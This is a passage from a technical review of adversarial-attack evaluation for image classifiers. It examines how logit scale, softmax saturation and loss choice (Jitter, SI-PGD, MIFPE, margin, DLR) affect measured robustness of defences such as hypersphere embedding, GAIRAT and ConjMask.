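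The noise therefore makes an attack move randomly while the softmax is confident and lets it follow the gradient once a wrong class comes close. If two wrong classes have equal probabilities, the one with the higher noise value gets more weight on that step, and a new draw may give more weight to the other. Without noise, nothing makes the attack switch between them.

Cross-entropy is different because it uses only the probability of the correct class. If we add noise to the softmax output, the loss becomes $-\log(s_y + n_y)$, and its gradient is

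$$-\frac{\nabla_x s_y}{s_y + n_y}$$

As long as the denominator is positive, the noise changes only the length of the gradient, so PGD takes the same step. Schwinn and colleagues found that noise did not improve cross-entropy. They gave a similar explanation, that noise on the other outputs does not affect this loss.

They also tried noise with the margin and DLR losses. These have no softmax, so they added the noise to the logits, with $\sigma$ multiplied by the largest logit. In the margin loss, the noise can change which wrong class is the runner-up. For the logits (4, 2, 1) and $\sigma = 0.1$, the third class overtakes the second in about 4% of draws, and the attack targets the third class for that step.

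None of this helps if the gradient has already vanished. Without the rescaling, if a network has a logit gap of 200, its softmax in single precision returns exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Every class then has zero weight regardless of the noise, because the weight of each wrong class contains the factor $s_k = 0$, and for the correct class $\bar e$ equals $e_y$. Adding noise to the logits would not help either, because changing the gap by a few tenths leaves it far above the point where the softmax underflows.

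### A network with very large logits

The defence of Mustafa and colleagues, which keeps the outputs for different classes far apart, is the best test of this in the comparison. Schwinn and colleagues found that its logits were exceptionally large. Under Auto-PGD with 100 steps, its robust accuracy was 19.12% with cross-entropy, 0.10% with the margin loss, 0.05% with the DLR loss and 0.02% with Jitter. By the time the noise came in, there was almost nothing left to remove. (The main table of the 2023 journal version gives 0.14% for Jitter, although two other tables in it give 0.02%. The difference is about a dozen pictures out of 10,000.)

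These figures suggest that saturation alone explains the attack's failure, whereas earlier tests by Croce and Hein suggested that step size mattered more. The gap between cross-entropy (8.16%) and the DLR loss (4.54%) was also much smaller in those tests. The two teams must have differed in some detail of the attack or the network. Neither set of results suggests that noise was important in breaking the network.

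### A network with very small logits

Noise made its largest difference on a network with the opposite problem. Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed training without adversarial examples. They added two penalties to the ordinary loss:

- The first takes pairs of pictures and divides the squared difference between the network's outputs by the squared distance between the pictures. It is large if the outputs change quickly from one picture to another.
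- The second takes two opposite corners of the region around a training picture and penalises differences in which of the network's ReLUs are active. The aim is a network that behaves like a single linear function near each picture.

Training took three hours on one GPU. The network had 90.91% clean accuracy and kept 70.08% accuracy under PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts, while the best adversarially trained network in the comparison kept 56.8%.

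The first penalty closely resembles clean logit pairing, and the network probably reduced it in the same way, by shrinking all its logits. Schwinn and colleagues found that its logits were close to zero and that even its most confident prediction had a probability below 0.51.

They then changed the attack's loss one part at a time, always with Auto-PGD. The figures are robust accuracies:

| Loss | Without noise | With noise |
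|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34% | no improvement |
| Cross-entropy on rescaled logits | 18.29% | not reported |
| Euclidean distance on rescaled logits | 18.13% | 7.54% |
| DLR | 21.22% | 7.61% |
| Margin | 47.78% | 35.21% |

Rescaling lowered accuracy by 34 points, switching from cross-entropy to the Euclidean distance had almost no effect, and adding noise lowered accuracy by another 10.6 points. Noise also lowered accuracy by 13.6 points with the DLR loss and 12.6 points with the margin loss. The DLR loss with noise did as well as Jitter, so the benefit of noise doesn't depend on Jitter's formula. With a larger budget of 200 steps from each of five starting points, Jitter reduced accuracy to 1.03%, compared with 12.43% for DLR without noise.

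The explanation for large logits doesn't account for the effect of the rescaling, because no gradient had vanished. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the loss changes too little from one step to the next when all the probabilities are similar. This can't be the full explanation, since PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. Another possibility is that the cross-entropy gradient is spread over all nine wrong classes when the logits are small. But the margin loss targets only the runner-up, and it did only slightly better than cross-entropy.

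The two losses that left accuracy near 50% have no divisor, while the three that brought it to about 20% all have a divisor that changes with the picture. This could be what matters. If the correct logit has the largest absolute value, the rescaled loss depends on the ratios $z_i / z_y$, and

$$\nabla_x \frac{z_i}{z_y} = \frac{1}{z_y}\left(\nabla_x z_i - \frac{z_i}{z_y}\,\nabla_x z_y\right)$$

For the logits (4, 2, 1), this puts half as much weight on lowering the correct logit as on raising the runner-up, whereas the margin loss weights them equally. Putting less weight on the correct logit had also helped the DLR loss against the defences with imbalanced gradients. An attacker could test whether the weighting matters by treating the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. Schwinn and colleagues report no such test, so this explanation remains a guess. Some fixed multiplier between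 the two extremes might also have worked.

AutoAttack confirms that the network has almost no real robustness. Croce and Hein's list of results gives 1.35% robust accuracy for a released network with a reported figure of 71.22%. The list survives in the revision history of *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a modified copy of their software. Jin and Rinard later described a different network that kept 40.54% accuracy under PGD and 36.90% under an extended version of AutoAttack, so its measured robustness was mostly real. However, its accuracy on clean images was much lower, at 69.95%.

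### Gains on ordinary robust models

The 2021 version covered 19 CIFAR-10 models. The journal version covers 21, plus seven CIFAR-100 models and two ImageNet models, and compares Jitter with five other attacks at 100 steps each. Jitter gave the lowest robust accuracy on every model except the Mustafa network. On CIFAR-10, excluding that network and Jin and Rinard's, robust accuracy under Jitter was 0.11 to 1.29 percentage points lower than under the best of the other five attacks, and about 0.6 points lower on average. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it was 0.39 to 1.81 points lower.

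On the same 19 CIFAR-10 models, adding noise lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.7 points with the margin loss and 0.8 points with the DLR loss. Schwinn and colleagues write that noise never made either loss worse, but their table shows that the DLR loss did worse with noise on three models, by at most 0.19 points.

The noisy margin loss came within 0.1 points of Jitter on average and beat it on eight of the 19 models. So for ordinary models, adding noise to the old margin loss gives an attacker nearly all of Jitter's benefit. Jitter's rescaling is useful for networks with unusual logits.

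On all 21 CIFAR-10 models, a single 100-step run of Jitter did better than five 200-step restarts with the DLR loss, which used ten times as many steps and no noise. This is good evidence that the noise changes the search in a way that restarts don't.

### Does variety explain the gains?

Schwinn and colleagues measured target diversity by counting the combinations of true and predicted class that an attack produced at least once. Jitter produced 36% more combinations than cross-entropy, 52% more than the margin loss and 155% more than the DLR loss. It also produced 57% more than the same Euclidean loss without noise. Adding noise to the margin and DLR losses raised their diversity by 49% and 56%, so most of the increase comes from the noise rather than the Euclidean distance.

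It is less clear whether more varied targets make the attack stronger. Of the three older losses, cross-entropy must have had the most varied targets, since Jitter's lead over it in variety was the smallest. Yet cross-entropy was weaker than the margin loss on 15 of the 19 ordinary CIFAR-10 models, so variety alone can't be enough. The noise could also help the attack escape poor local maxima, which Schwinn and colleagues mention but leave for later work.

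The straight line from the original picture to the adversarial one crossed the decision boundary 87% of the way along on average for Jitter and 48% for DLR, even for pictures that were easy to attack. The paper presents this as evidence that Jitter finds directions that look unpromising at first. But Jitter also shrinks its changes after succeeding, which would by itself leave the final picture just beyond the boundary. A comparison without that step would be more convincing.

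### Noise against one attack per class

The five other attacks in the comparison were all untargeted, so they accepted any wrong class. Schwinn and colleagues left out attacks that target each class in turn because these take a lot of computation and scale badly to datasets with many classes. But a targeted attack is the natural comparison, since it also makes the search try more classes, and does so systematically.

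Seven ordinary CIFAR-10 models appear in both their tests and those of Croce and Hein, with the same perturbation limit of 8/255. The table names each model after its first developer. The targeted DLR attack uses 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes, so its budget is slightly smaller than the longer Jitter attack's.

| Model | DLR, 1,000 steps | Jitter, 100 steps | Jitter, 1,000 steps | Targeted DLR, 900 steps | AutoAttack |
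|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong | 46.69% | 44.49% | 43.45% | 43.22% | 43.21% |
| Zhang | 47.31% | 46.01% | 45.79% | 44.85% | 44.83% |
| Ding | 50.19% | 47.85% | 43.62% | 41.74% | 41.44% |
| Engstrom | 52.59% | 51.08% | 50.83% | 49.32% | 49.25% |
| Rice | 55.70% | 54.36% | 53.66% | 53.43% | 53.42% |
| Hendrycks | 56.98% | 55.94% | 55.10% | 54.94% | 54.92% |
| Carmon | 60.62% | 60.08% | 59.90% | 59.54% | 59.53% |

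The targeted attack was stronger than Jitter on all seven models, by between 0.16 and 1.88 points. On the Ding network, which was trained with max-margin adversarial training, Jitter lowered accuracy by 6.6 points more than the DLR loss did with the same budget, and the targeted attack lowered it by nearly two points more than Jitter. Adding Jitter to AutoAttack would probably change the results little on models like these.

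An attacker doesn't need to target every class, which weakens the objection about scaling. Croce and Hein target only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, even on ImageNet. On an ImageNet network by Engstrom and colleagues, this attack reduced robust accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 32.0% for the untargeted DLR loss. Schwinn and colleagues measured 30.33% with Jitter on what appears to be the same network, though with far fewer steps. Jitter is still useful as a quick test when there is time for only one run.

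The remaining limitations are modest. Schwinn and colleagues used 100 images to choose $\sigma$ for each model from five values. An attacker is free to do this, but the rival losses had no setting to tune. The exact value doesn't seem to matter much, since values from 0.05 to 0.2 worked about equally well and noise did more harm than good on average only above 0.25. All 30 models were trained to resist attacks that limit the largest change to any colour value, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of limit.

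### Later tests

Jitter has not always done well when later work has used it alongside other attacks. *DD-RobustBench* (2024) tests networks trained on distilled datasets, which are small synthetic substitutes for full datasets, and includes networks trained on the full data for comparison. One network trained on full data had 84.45% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 1.10% under PGD, 0.78% under an attack with the margin loss, and 3.18% under FGSM, which takes only one step, but only to 9.04% under Jitter. On two other datasets, Jitter reduced accuracy to less than 0.4%.

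The gradient formula suggests why the result was poor. Networks without a defence are often very confident, and on a confident prediction the noise can be much larger than the signal, so that the attack moves in nearly random directions. A smaller $\sigma$ might have fixed this.

Other ways of adding variety give gains of about the same size. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switches between cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss during one attack, and reports robust accuracy 0.42 points lower on average than under the strongest single AutoAttack attack it tested. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) changes how the attack chooses its direction and beats Auto-PGD by roughly 0.4 to 0.9 points with the margin loss or the DLR loss on most of 30 models.

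Nobody seems to have repeated the original comparison on the newest robust models. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) compares a new loss with five older ones on 29 RobustBench models, but Jitter is not one of the five.

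## Models trained to have small or normalised logits, 2020 to 2026

Attacks can fail because of the scale of a model's logits, and one possible remedy is to hold that scale constant inside the model. From 2020, researchers built classifiers whose logits stay the same size however large the network's weights become. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change the model's decisions, so fixing their scale can't by itself make a network more robust, though it might improve training. The best-known method of this kind beat a comparable network by 4.6 points under a cross-entropy attack, but by only 0.3 points under the strongest attacks. Three other training methods seemed to give larger gains, which mostly or entirely disappeared under better attacks.

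### Logits as cosines

A network's earlier layers turn the picture into a list of numbers called features, $f$. The last layer usually has one list of weights $w_i$ for each class, and computes the logit from the two lists and a constant $b_i$:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot f + b_i = \lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert f \rVert \cos\theta_i + b_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) added hypersphere embedding to adversarial training. This method drops the constant and divides both lists by their lengths. The logits are then the cosines, so they lie between −1 and 1, and training can't inflate them.

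With ten classes, such logits can never give the correct class a probability above 0.45. The training loss therefore multiplies the cosines by $s = 15$, after subtracting a margin $m = 0.2$ from the correct one to push the classes further apart:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_i}}$$

The finished network uses the plain cosines.

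Part of the argument for the method is that it strengthens the attacks used in training, which should make the network more robust. Without the constants, changing the length of the features can't change the decision, but an ordinary attack uses part of each step to change that length. Pang and colleagues tested this on a normally trained network, where two PGD steps left 50.37% accuracy with the ordinary features and 33.75% when the attacker normalised them.

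On CIFAR-10, hypersphere embedding raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network under 20 steps of PGD from 53.97% to 59.36%. Normalising only the features gave 54.46% and normalising only the weights gave 53.93%, while normalising both gave 58.95%, even without the margin. When only one is normalised, the other can still make the logits larger. Most of the gain therefore appeared only once the scale was fixed, as we would expect if the small scale was weakening the attack.

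Pang and colleagues checked for this by attacking the network with its training loss, which includes the factor of 15. Accuracy fell to 55.25%, so the gain over the ordinary network shrank from 5.4 percentage points to 1.3.

Yu and Xu later ran 100 steps of PGD with several losses on a larger version and on other adversarially trained networks. The last column gives the lowest figure on the RobustBench leaderboard:

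| Training | Clean | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.14% | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.74% |
| Rice, same network design | 85.34% | 56.85% | 55.22% | 55.97% | 53.42% |
| TRADES, narrower network | 84.92% | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.08% |

(TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked pictures.)

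The remaining advantage over the network of the same design is 0.32 points, which could be chance. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) trained each network in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* three times, and the AutoAttack results for ordinary adversarial training had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points.

Cross-entropy probably did so badly because it spreads its gradient over all the wrong classes when the logits are close together. Vanishing gradients can't be the cause, since the logit gaps in this network are below about 1. If the correct class has a cosine of 0.7, the runner-up 0.3 and the other eight classes −0.1, the runner-up gets only 16% of the weight on wrong classes. Multiplying the cosines by 15 raises its share to 98%. The margin loss gives the runner-up all the weight at any scale, and it removed six of the 7.7 points of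 apparent robustness. In Yu and Xu's tests, cross-entropy on suitably rescaled logits reduced robust accuracy further, to 53.85%.

Work on the method has continued. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) adds two penalties on the angles during training.

### An attack that uses the angles

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, used the same cosines to attack ordinary networks. Their attack, SI-PGD, is PGD with the loss

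$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos\theta_y}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s\cos\theta_i}}, \qquad s = 15$$

Multiplying the network's logits by a positive number changes the lengths in the earlier formula but not the angles, so the attack takes the same steps. The scaled cosines differ by at most 30, which is too little for the softmax weights to underflow. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gradient can't vanish, which is true of the softmax, but it can still vanish in the earlier layers.

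They multiplied the logits of a TRADES network by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Accuracy under ordinary PGD changed considerably over this range, while accuracy under SI-PGD stayed constant, as follows from its formula.

SI-PGD attacks a slightly different classifier from the real one, because its cosines leave out the constants and the lengths of the weight lists. The class with the largest cosine therefore need not have the largest logit. In practice this did little harm. On seven adversarially trained networks, 20 steps of SI-PGD left accuracy 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than cross-entropy did, but only 0.2 to 1.2 points lower than the margin loss did. It was still much weaker than AutoAttack, leaving 62.34% accuracy on the Carmon network compared with AutoAttack's 59.53%.

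### The matching defence

Xu and colleagues also used the cosines to build a defence. It trains on images made with SI-PGD and adds 0.2 times the hypersphere-embedding loss to the usual training loss. Unlike hypersphere embedding, it uses the cosines only during training and keeps the network's ordinary logits, so the finished model isn't scale-invariant.

The defence did face independent attacks. Xu and colleagues added it to four forms of adversarial training and ran AutoAttack on 20 pairs of networks, with and without the addition. The average changes in robust accuracy, in percentage points, were:

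| Dataset | Pairs of networks | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| SVHN | 4 | +1.3 | +1.5 |

On CIFAR-10, almost all of the gain under PGD was only apparent robustness. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, three of the four defended networks did about half a point better, and the TRADES network did 0.7 points worse. On SVHN, the gain held up in all four networks, so the added loss may really help there.

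SI-PGD is a poor test of the defence that trains on it. On an ordinary TRADES network, it was slightly stronger than the margin loss, leaving accuracy at 52.24% compared with 52.67%, but on the defended version it was weaker, at 54.77% compared with 53.56%. When Xu and colleagues raised the multiplier $s$ in steps from 10 to 60, accuracy under SI-PGD rose from 53.34% to 58.47%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.05% to 49.06%. Choosing $s$ by accuracy under SI-PGD would therefore have selected one of the least robust networks.

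They also added the defence to four faster training methods, but tested those only with PGD on cross-entropy, the margin loss and the cosine loss. Accuracy under the strongest of these attacks fell for one of the four methods, FreeAT.

The same experiments include the cleanest test of hypersphere embedding, because the network and the basic training method are the same:

| Dataset | TRADES, PGD | With hypersphere embedding, PGD | TRADES, AutoAttack | With hypersphere embedding, AutoAttack |
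|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.23% | 61.45% | 50.06% | 49.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.39% | 31.70% | 25.04% | 23.93% |
| SVHN | 61.28% | 67.32% | 50.82% | 51.90% |

On SVHN about one point of a six-point gain survived, and on the other two datasets nothing did.

### Reweighted training pictures

A training method can also shrink the logits as a side effect. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, gives more weight to training pictures that are easy to attack. The reasoning is that a network trained on high-loss pictures learns to stop the attack from producing them, so training has to emphasise the vulnerable pictures explicitly.

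For each picture, the method counts how many of PGD's $\mathcal{K}$ steps it takes to fool the network. If this number is $\kappa$, the picture's weight in the training loss is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/\mathcal{K})\big)}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting. With $\lambda = 0$, a picture that fails immediately has a weight of almost 1, one that fails halfway has 0.5, and one that survives every step has about 0.00005. Pictures that the network already handles well practically drop out of the training, so little pushes their logits further apart.

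GAIRAT's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.76%, about seven points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained GAIRAT without extra data and multiplied the logits by 10 inside the attack. They compared it with ordinary adversarial training and with "friendly" adversarial training, which uses milder attacks. The methods' inventors reported the figures for the original logits. The PGD+ attack takes 40 steps from each of five starting points.

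| Training | PGD, 20 steps | Logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Multiplying the logits made the attack ten points stronger on GAIRAT and weaker on the other two. Hitaj and colleagues tried multipliers from 0.01 to 100 and found that 10 worked best on GAIRAT and 1 on the others. An attack with 200 small steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so more steps would not have exposed the problem.

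### Did the multiplication restore gradients?

Hitaj and colleagues say that multiplying the logits restored the gradients that GAIRAT had masked. They cite Croce and Hein's experiment on Atzmon's model, but that experiment reduced the number of zeros in the gradient by dividing the logits. Multiplying them brings the softmax closer to saturation, as Hitaj and colleagues themselves argue for the other two networks, where they say the gradient flows less at a multiplier of 10. They give no count of zero gradients for GAIRAT.

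The class-weighting effect is a better explanation for GAIRAT. Kanai and colleagues plotted the margins between the correct logit and the highest wrong one on attacked training images. The margins formed two groups, one small and one large, under ordinary adversarial training, but a single sharp peak near zero under GAIRAT. When margins are this small, multiplying the logits by 10 concentrates the attack on the nearest wrong class.

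If this is right, attacks that target one class at a time should also do well against GAIRAT. Kanai and colleagues ran the parts of AutoAttack separately on GAIRAT and similar methods. Under cross-entropy attacks, almost all of these methods looked better than ordinary adversarial training, but they were less accurate than it under the strongest attack. This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't rule out other causes. Hitaj and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack or the DLR loss, and PGD with the margin loss would have been a more direct test.

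The class-weighting effect doesn't fully explain why the attack became 5.9 points weaker on the ordinary network. A large multiplier makes cross-entropy behave like the margin loss, but in Croce and Hein's tests on the network of Mądry and colleagues, the margin loss was only about one point weaker than cross-entropy. Rounding probably explains the rest. The multiplier turns a logit gap of 5 into 50, and above a gap of about 17, single precision rounds the correct class's part of the gradient to zero. Repeating the attack in double precision would test this.

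GAIRAT was less robust than ordinary adversarial training, the method it was meant to improve. Kanai and colleagues measured its accuracy under AutoAttack at 37.7% on a small network, compared with 48.0% for ordinary adversarial training, and at 41.8% compared with 51.9% on a larger one. Small logit margins alone don't prove that a model is vulnerable, so they also compared the margins with the size of the logits' gradients. By this measure too, most of the reweighting methods left more images vulnerable than ordinary adversarial training did. Earlier work had blamed GAIRAT's high entropy, meaning that its predicted probabilities are nearly equal, but small logit margins also produce high entropy.

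Their own remedy replaces cross-entropy for the pictures with the smallest margins. The new loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which pushes the logits further apart:

$$L = -z_y + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log(1 + e^{z_i})$$

Using it for 40% of the images in each batch raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.0% to 49.4%. Using it for more images widened the margins further but reduced robustness on test images because the network overfitted the training set, so larger margins are not a reliable sign of robustness either.

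### High temperature without distillation

The mistake behind defensive distillation reappeared in 2025. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained networks on clean pictures with the logits divided by a temperature, then removed the division for testing and for the attacks. This keeps the part of defensive distillation that made the logits large and leaves out the second network. Their results for a CIFAR-10 network were:

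| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | C&W attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

The last PGD figure is 19 points above the best model on RobustBench, and PGD lowered the clean accuracy by less than one point. The sudden rise between temperatures 10 and 30 also looks like underflow. If the logit gaps are around 10 at a temperature of 1 and grow in proportion to the temperature, they reach about 100 at a temperature of 10 and 300 at 30. Single-precision weights underflow at a gap of 103.

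Xuan and colleagues explain the result differently. They found that training at high temperatures places an image's features at nearly equal distances from all the wrong classes, and argue that this leaves PGD without a clear target class. A network with inflated logits saturates when attacked at a temperature of 1, although they write that this temperature leaves the gradients "not attenuated". In their plots, PGD hardly changed the logits of the networks trained at high temperatures, as we would expect if the gradients had vanished. They do not report an attack that divides the logits by the training temperature, the correction Carlini and Wagner used in 2016.

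The C&W figures of 35% to 43% at high temperatures are a poor estimate of true robustness because the attack was weak. It left 19.19% accuracy on the network trained at a temperature of 1, whose accuracy PGD reduced to zero. Xuan and colleagues accept that their networks don't resist targeted attacks. They count the DLR loss and FAB as targeted because both aim for a chosen wrong class, and they give no AutoAttack results. An adversarial example counts against robustness whether or not the attack that found it was targeted, so this concession removes most of the claim.

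They also tried high temperatures in adversarial training, but only for the loss on clean images. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% to 49.16% at a temperature of 70. Since they used no other attack, it is unclear how much of this gain is real.

### ConjMask and logit regularisation

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, describe ConjMask, an alternative to adversarial training that needs less computation. It takes a network trained on clean pictures and trains it further, masking parts of any picture that the network gets wrong or classifies with less than 20% confidence. To choose those parts, the method multiplies each colour value by its entry in the loss gradient, then mixes random noise into the places with the largest products. Pictures are not masked once training is finished.

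Zhang and colleagues tested it with three attacks: PGD with 20 steps, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, and Auto-PGD on the DLR loss. They then added LogitReg, a penalty on the variance of the logits, which closely resembles logit squeezing. This second version also includes a term that makes predictions for masked pictures agree with those for a uniform picture of the same average brightness. The CIFAR-10 results were:

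| Network and training | Clean | PGD | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| ResNet-18, ConjMask | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ResNet-18, ConjMask + LogitReg | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| EfficientNet-B0, TRADES | 56.88% | 30.65% | 30.48% | 28.05% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask | 83.91% | 69.10% | 68.28% | 0.20% |
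| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask + LogitReg | 81.18% | 48.48% | 21.89% | 28.36% |
| ViT-Tiny, TRADES | 71.95% | 32.95% | 32.46% | 35.51% |
| ViT-Tiny, ConjMask | 71.49% | 39.19% | 29.49% | 13.96% |
| ViT-Tiny, ConjMask + LogitReg | 71.24% | 43.15% | 14.59% | 15.91% |

The lowest figure in each row is the best estimate of robustness, so ConjMask alone gave almost no robustness on the first two networks. Zhang and colleagues interpret the difference between the losses as a sign that ConjMask protects against one kind of attack direction. A simpler possibility is that it stalls cross-entropy attacks, as very large logits do. That would fit the fall from 77.02% to 36.92% on ResNet-18 after they penalised the spread of the logits. However, they don't report the logit gaps, and large logits would not explain why accuracy under the DLR loss rose at the same time.

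LogitReg recovered considerable accuracy under the DLR loss on two of the three networks. Zhang and colleagues point out that its 43.29% on ResNet-18 is close to the TRADES figure and that it took about a third of the training time. But LogitReg's lowest accuracy on that network is 36.92%, five percentage points below the lowest for TRADES. The gap is six points on EfficientNet-B0 and 18 on ViT-Tiny.

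Even these lowest figures are probably too high. On ResNet-18 with LogitReg, Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by 26 points more than PGD did with the same loss, so the result depends heavily on how the attack searches. Earlier networks with squeezed logits appeared robust until the attacker used many starting points. Zhang and colleagues state that they don't claim a full AutoAttack evaluation, and their comparison leaves out the targeted DLR loss, FAB and Square.

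## Rescaled cross-entropy and the dispute over rounding error, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Yu and Xu proposed a loss that rescales the logits at every attack step before applying ordinary cross-entropy. In 100 steps, attacks using this loss came within 0.6 points of the best known result on all 19 CIFAR-10 models they tested with the usual kind of perturbation limit. They credited this to smaller rounding errors, but their experiments support that explanation for only one of the models. On the rest, rescaling probably helps because it changes how much weight the attack gives each wrong class. Rounding may still matter inside vision transformers, which apply a softmax in every layer.

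### Setting the logit gap to 1

The loss is called MIFPE, for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors". If $\Delta$ is the logit gap, the attacker maximises

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad T = 1$$

For the logits (4, 2, 1), the gap between the two largest is 2, so dividing by it gives rescaled logits of (2, 1, 0.5) and a loss of 0.464. For (40, 20, 10), the gap is 20, and the rescaled logits and the loss are the same. The loss is therefore scale-invariant, and the two largest rescaled logits are always 1 apart, far below the gap of 103 at which single precision underflows.

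The software treats $\Delta$ as a fixed number when it differentiates this loss. Otherwise the attack would fail, because the rescaled gap is 1 for every picture and no change to the pixels could narrow it. With two classes, the loss would always be log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313 and its gradient would be zero. With $\Delta$ fixed during a step, any change that narrows the real gap raises the loss. The attacker recalculates $\Delta$ for the next step.

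With $\Delta$ fixed, MIFPE is cross-entropy on logits multiplied by a positive number. In exact arithmetic, it can therefore change a PGD step only by changing the weights on the wrong classes.

### Where the gains were

Yu and Xu ran PGD for 100 steps with each loss and compared the results with the lowest figures on RobustBench, which came from at least 4,900 steps. Four of their CIFAR-10 models show the range:

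| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Engstrom | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 49.84% | 49.25% |
| Wong | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

On Atzmon's model, MIFPE beat cross-entropy by 39 points but the margin loss by only 0.01 points, or one picture in 10,000. On the other 18 models, it beat the best of the three older losses by 0.42 to 2.18 points, about one point on average. So MIFPE's gain over the best older loss was smallest on the one model whose logits are thousands apart, where floating-point errors are certainly severe.

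Yu and Xu also added MIFPE to existing attacks. Accuracy fell from 79.83% to 49.76% under FGSM, from 45.90% to 40.49% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, and from 40.22% to 39.89% under AutoAttack. The table's caption names TRADES, but the figures match Atzmon's model, and a neighbouring table has the opposite mistake. The thirty-point drop under FGSM is therefore not a result for an ordinary robust model. On TRADES, MIFPE lowered accuracy under plain PGD by about two points, from 55.46% to 53.42%.

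### The argument for rounding error

Underflow can explain why cross-entropy attacks fail on Atzmon's model, where most logit gaps are between several thousand and 25,000. But cross-entropy attacks also overestimated the robustness of two networks with much smaller gaps, by 7.7 points for the hypersphere-embedding network, where the gaps reach only about 0.8, and by 2.1 points for the TRADES network, where they reach about 10. Yu and Xu accept that underflow can't explain these overestimates and attribute them to rounding error instead.

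They first calculated the relative error in the gradient for a two-class problem in half precision at different values of $T$. When $T$ was above the underflow limit, the error was 100%. It was much smaller below the limit, was lowest near $T = 1$, and rose again as $T$ approached zero. They then attacked the TRADES network with $T$ fixed at different values, and its measured accuracy followed a similar curve.

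Yu and Xu also tracked the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one during attacks on TRADES. On images where cross-entropy failed but MIFPE succeeded, the gap shrank quickly towards zero under cross-entropy and then stayed slightly positive, while under MIFPE it passed smoothly through zero. They argue that rounding error grows as the gap closes, so an ordinary attack becomes less effective as it nears the decision boundary.

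PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components, which is a problem for this argument. In a two-class problem, a single weight multiplies the whole gradient. An error of 50% in that weight would change the gradient's length but not any of its signs, so the error that Yu and Xu calculated could not misdirect PGD unless the gradient vanished.

With more classes, errors in the weights could change some signs, but in single precision these errors are tiny. Rounding changes $p_y - 1$ by at most about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. At a logit gap of 10, the largest in the TRADES network, the true value is about $-4.5 \times 10^{-5}$, so the relative error is roughly 0.1%, and near the decision boundary it is less than one part in a million. An error this small can change the sign only for a pixel where the terms of the gradient almost cancel.

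### The same curve in three number formats

Yu and Xu repeated the experiment in half, single and double precision, and the three curves had a similar shape. They differed in the value of $T$ at which the attack failed altogether, as expected from the underflow limits. Accuracy under ordinary PGD was also nearly the same in all three formats. If rounding were misleading the attack, double precision should have removed nearly all of the problem, because its relative rounding error is about four trillion times smaller than that of half precision.

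Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision is impractical because it takes more computation and hardly helps. A more natural conclusion is that something other than rounding weakened cross-entropy on this network.

Half precision may be a partial exception. Yu and Xu found that at this precision the share of pixels the attack left unchanged rose and fell with the measured accuracy, so small gradient entries probably did vanish. But accuracy also rose as $T$ moved away from 1 in double precision, where gradient entries should almost never vanish.

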